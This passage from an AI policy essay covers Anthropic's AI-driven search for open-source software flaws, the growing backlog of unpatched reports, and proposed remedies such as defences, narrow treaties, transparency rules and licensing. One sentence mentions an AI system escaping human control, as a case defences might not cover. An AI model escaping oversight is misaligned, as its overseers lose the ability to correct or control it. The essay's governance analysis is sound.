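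Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, has done much worse. Anthropic uses its models to search this code too, reports flaws to the maintainers, and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
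|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived. When GLM-5.3 became downloadable, maintainers had patched between 97 and 629 flaws, so the great majority of those reported were still open.

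The search had also found 37,966 possible flaws by November, most of which nobody had checked. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. In May it said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can't include flaws still unpatched at the time. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since early September. KIberblick explains that this figure covers only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every fix that a maintainer has released. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

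Some open reports pose no danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check, and many were recent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Perhaps the fixes came in time, or most of the flaws were of little use to criminals. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to check its results.

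Searching harder for flaws can even slow down fixing them. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026), a software maintainer's account, describes projects flooded with reports. Someone has to judge how serious each report is and check that the proposed fix doesn't break something else, so each flaw takes longer to fix as other people find more of them.

Even after a patch is finished, attackers can exploit the flaw before users install it, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents are shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation.

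More money could speed up the repairs. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in Claude usage credits for open-source security, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The credits can help write and test patches, but they don't pay volunteers to review them.

No law required Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and Z.ai did much to end the head start by publishing a comparable one. The American government made the defenders' work harder for two weeks in June, when its export directive cut them off from the newer Mythos 5. The episode therefore supports restraint by leading developers, but it is only indirect evidence for laws that require restraint. Such a law could have made a less cautious American company wait too, but not Z.ai, and it would have helped the maintainers only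 if it also funded repairs.

### What the proposed remedies would reach

| Remedy | Foreign governments | Criminals | Wealthy individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger defences | Raise the cost of an attack, but a state can keep trying | Stop many attacks, whichever model the criminal uses | Same as for criminals |
| Narrow international agreements | Bind governments that join and comply | Work only through members' own laws and police | Work only through members' own laws and police |
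| Domestic transparency | No direct effect | No direct effect, though incident reports can warn victims | Affects only those who run a large developer |
| Licensing | No direct effect | Delays access to new models until comparable ones appear elsewhere | Covers a large training run at home, but not a downloaded model |

Stronger defences have the widest reach because they work without anyone identifying the attacker. Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and improving disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment. Screening DNA orders would hinder a terrorist whether or not an AI model had advised him. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limits on development would become less feasible as the number of developers grew, and that society should also learn to adapt.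 The open-source backlog shows how slow adaptation can be. Toner accepts that defences may come too late if AI advances very fast, and she doesn't claim that they would work against an AI system that escaped human control.

Koonin also favours defence, along with treaties on a few narrow subjects: autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, the use of AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he considers better than nothing even though some members have violated it. National law matters here too, because the convention binds governments and requires each of them to make the banned activities a crime for its own people. A similar AI treaty would reach a group like Aum Shinrikyo only through such laws. In a collection of essays from Brookings, American and Chinese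 experts explore whether their countries could coordinate against misuse of AI by non-state actors, which both have reason to fear.

Koonin also wants transparency at home. He would require frontier developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body see them in confidence. He also likes the idea of a supervisor that can demand changes before a problem becomes a public crisis. This is stricter in one respect than SB 53, which gives the state no power to order changes to a model. So the best-known sceptic of regulating AI development would still impose a national rule on the companies a government can reach. He rejects a requirement for approval before release, because it suggests a control over the technology that no single country has.

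Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes licences for training runs above a compute threshold, and a regulator that can test a finished model and stop its general release. Otherwise, it argues, the public has to hope that the next company will be as cautious as Anthropic was. The training licence could cover an heiress with a private data centre, whose model SB 53 barely regulates. The power to stop a release wouldn't affect her if she kept the model to herself, and it wouldn't have covered OpenAI's internal prototype either.

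The capability lag limits how long a pause can protect people from misuse. If comparable open-weight models appear after about six months, a year-long pause on an American release would work for only the first half of the year. After that, criminals could download a foreign model while American defenders were still waiting for their own. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government in that position would demand stronger powers, such as limits on open-weight models or on where researchers may travel. They ask anyone who proposes licensing to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.
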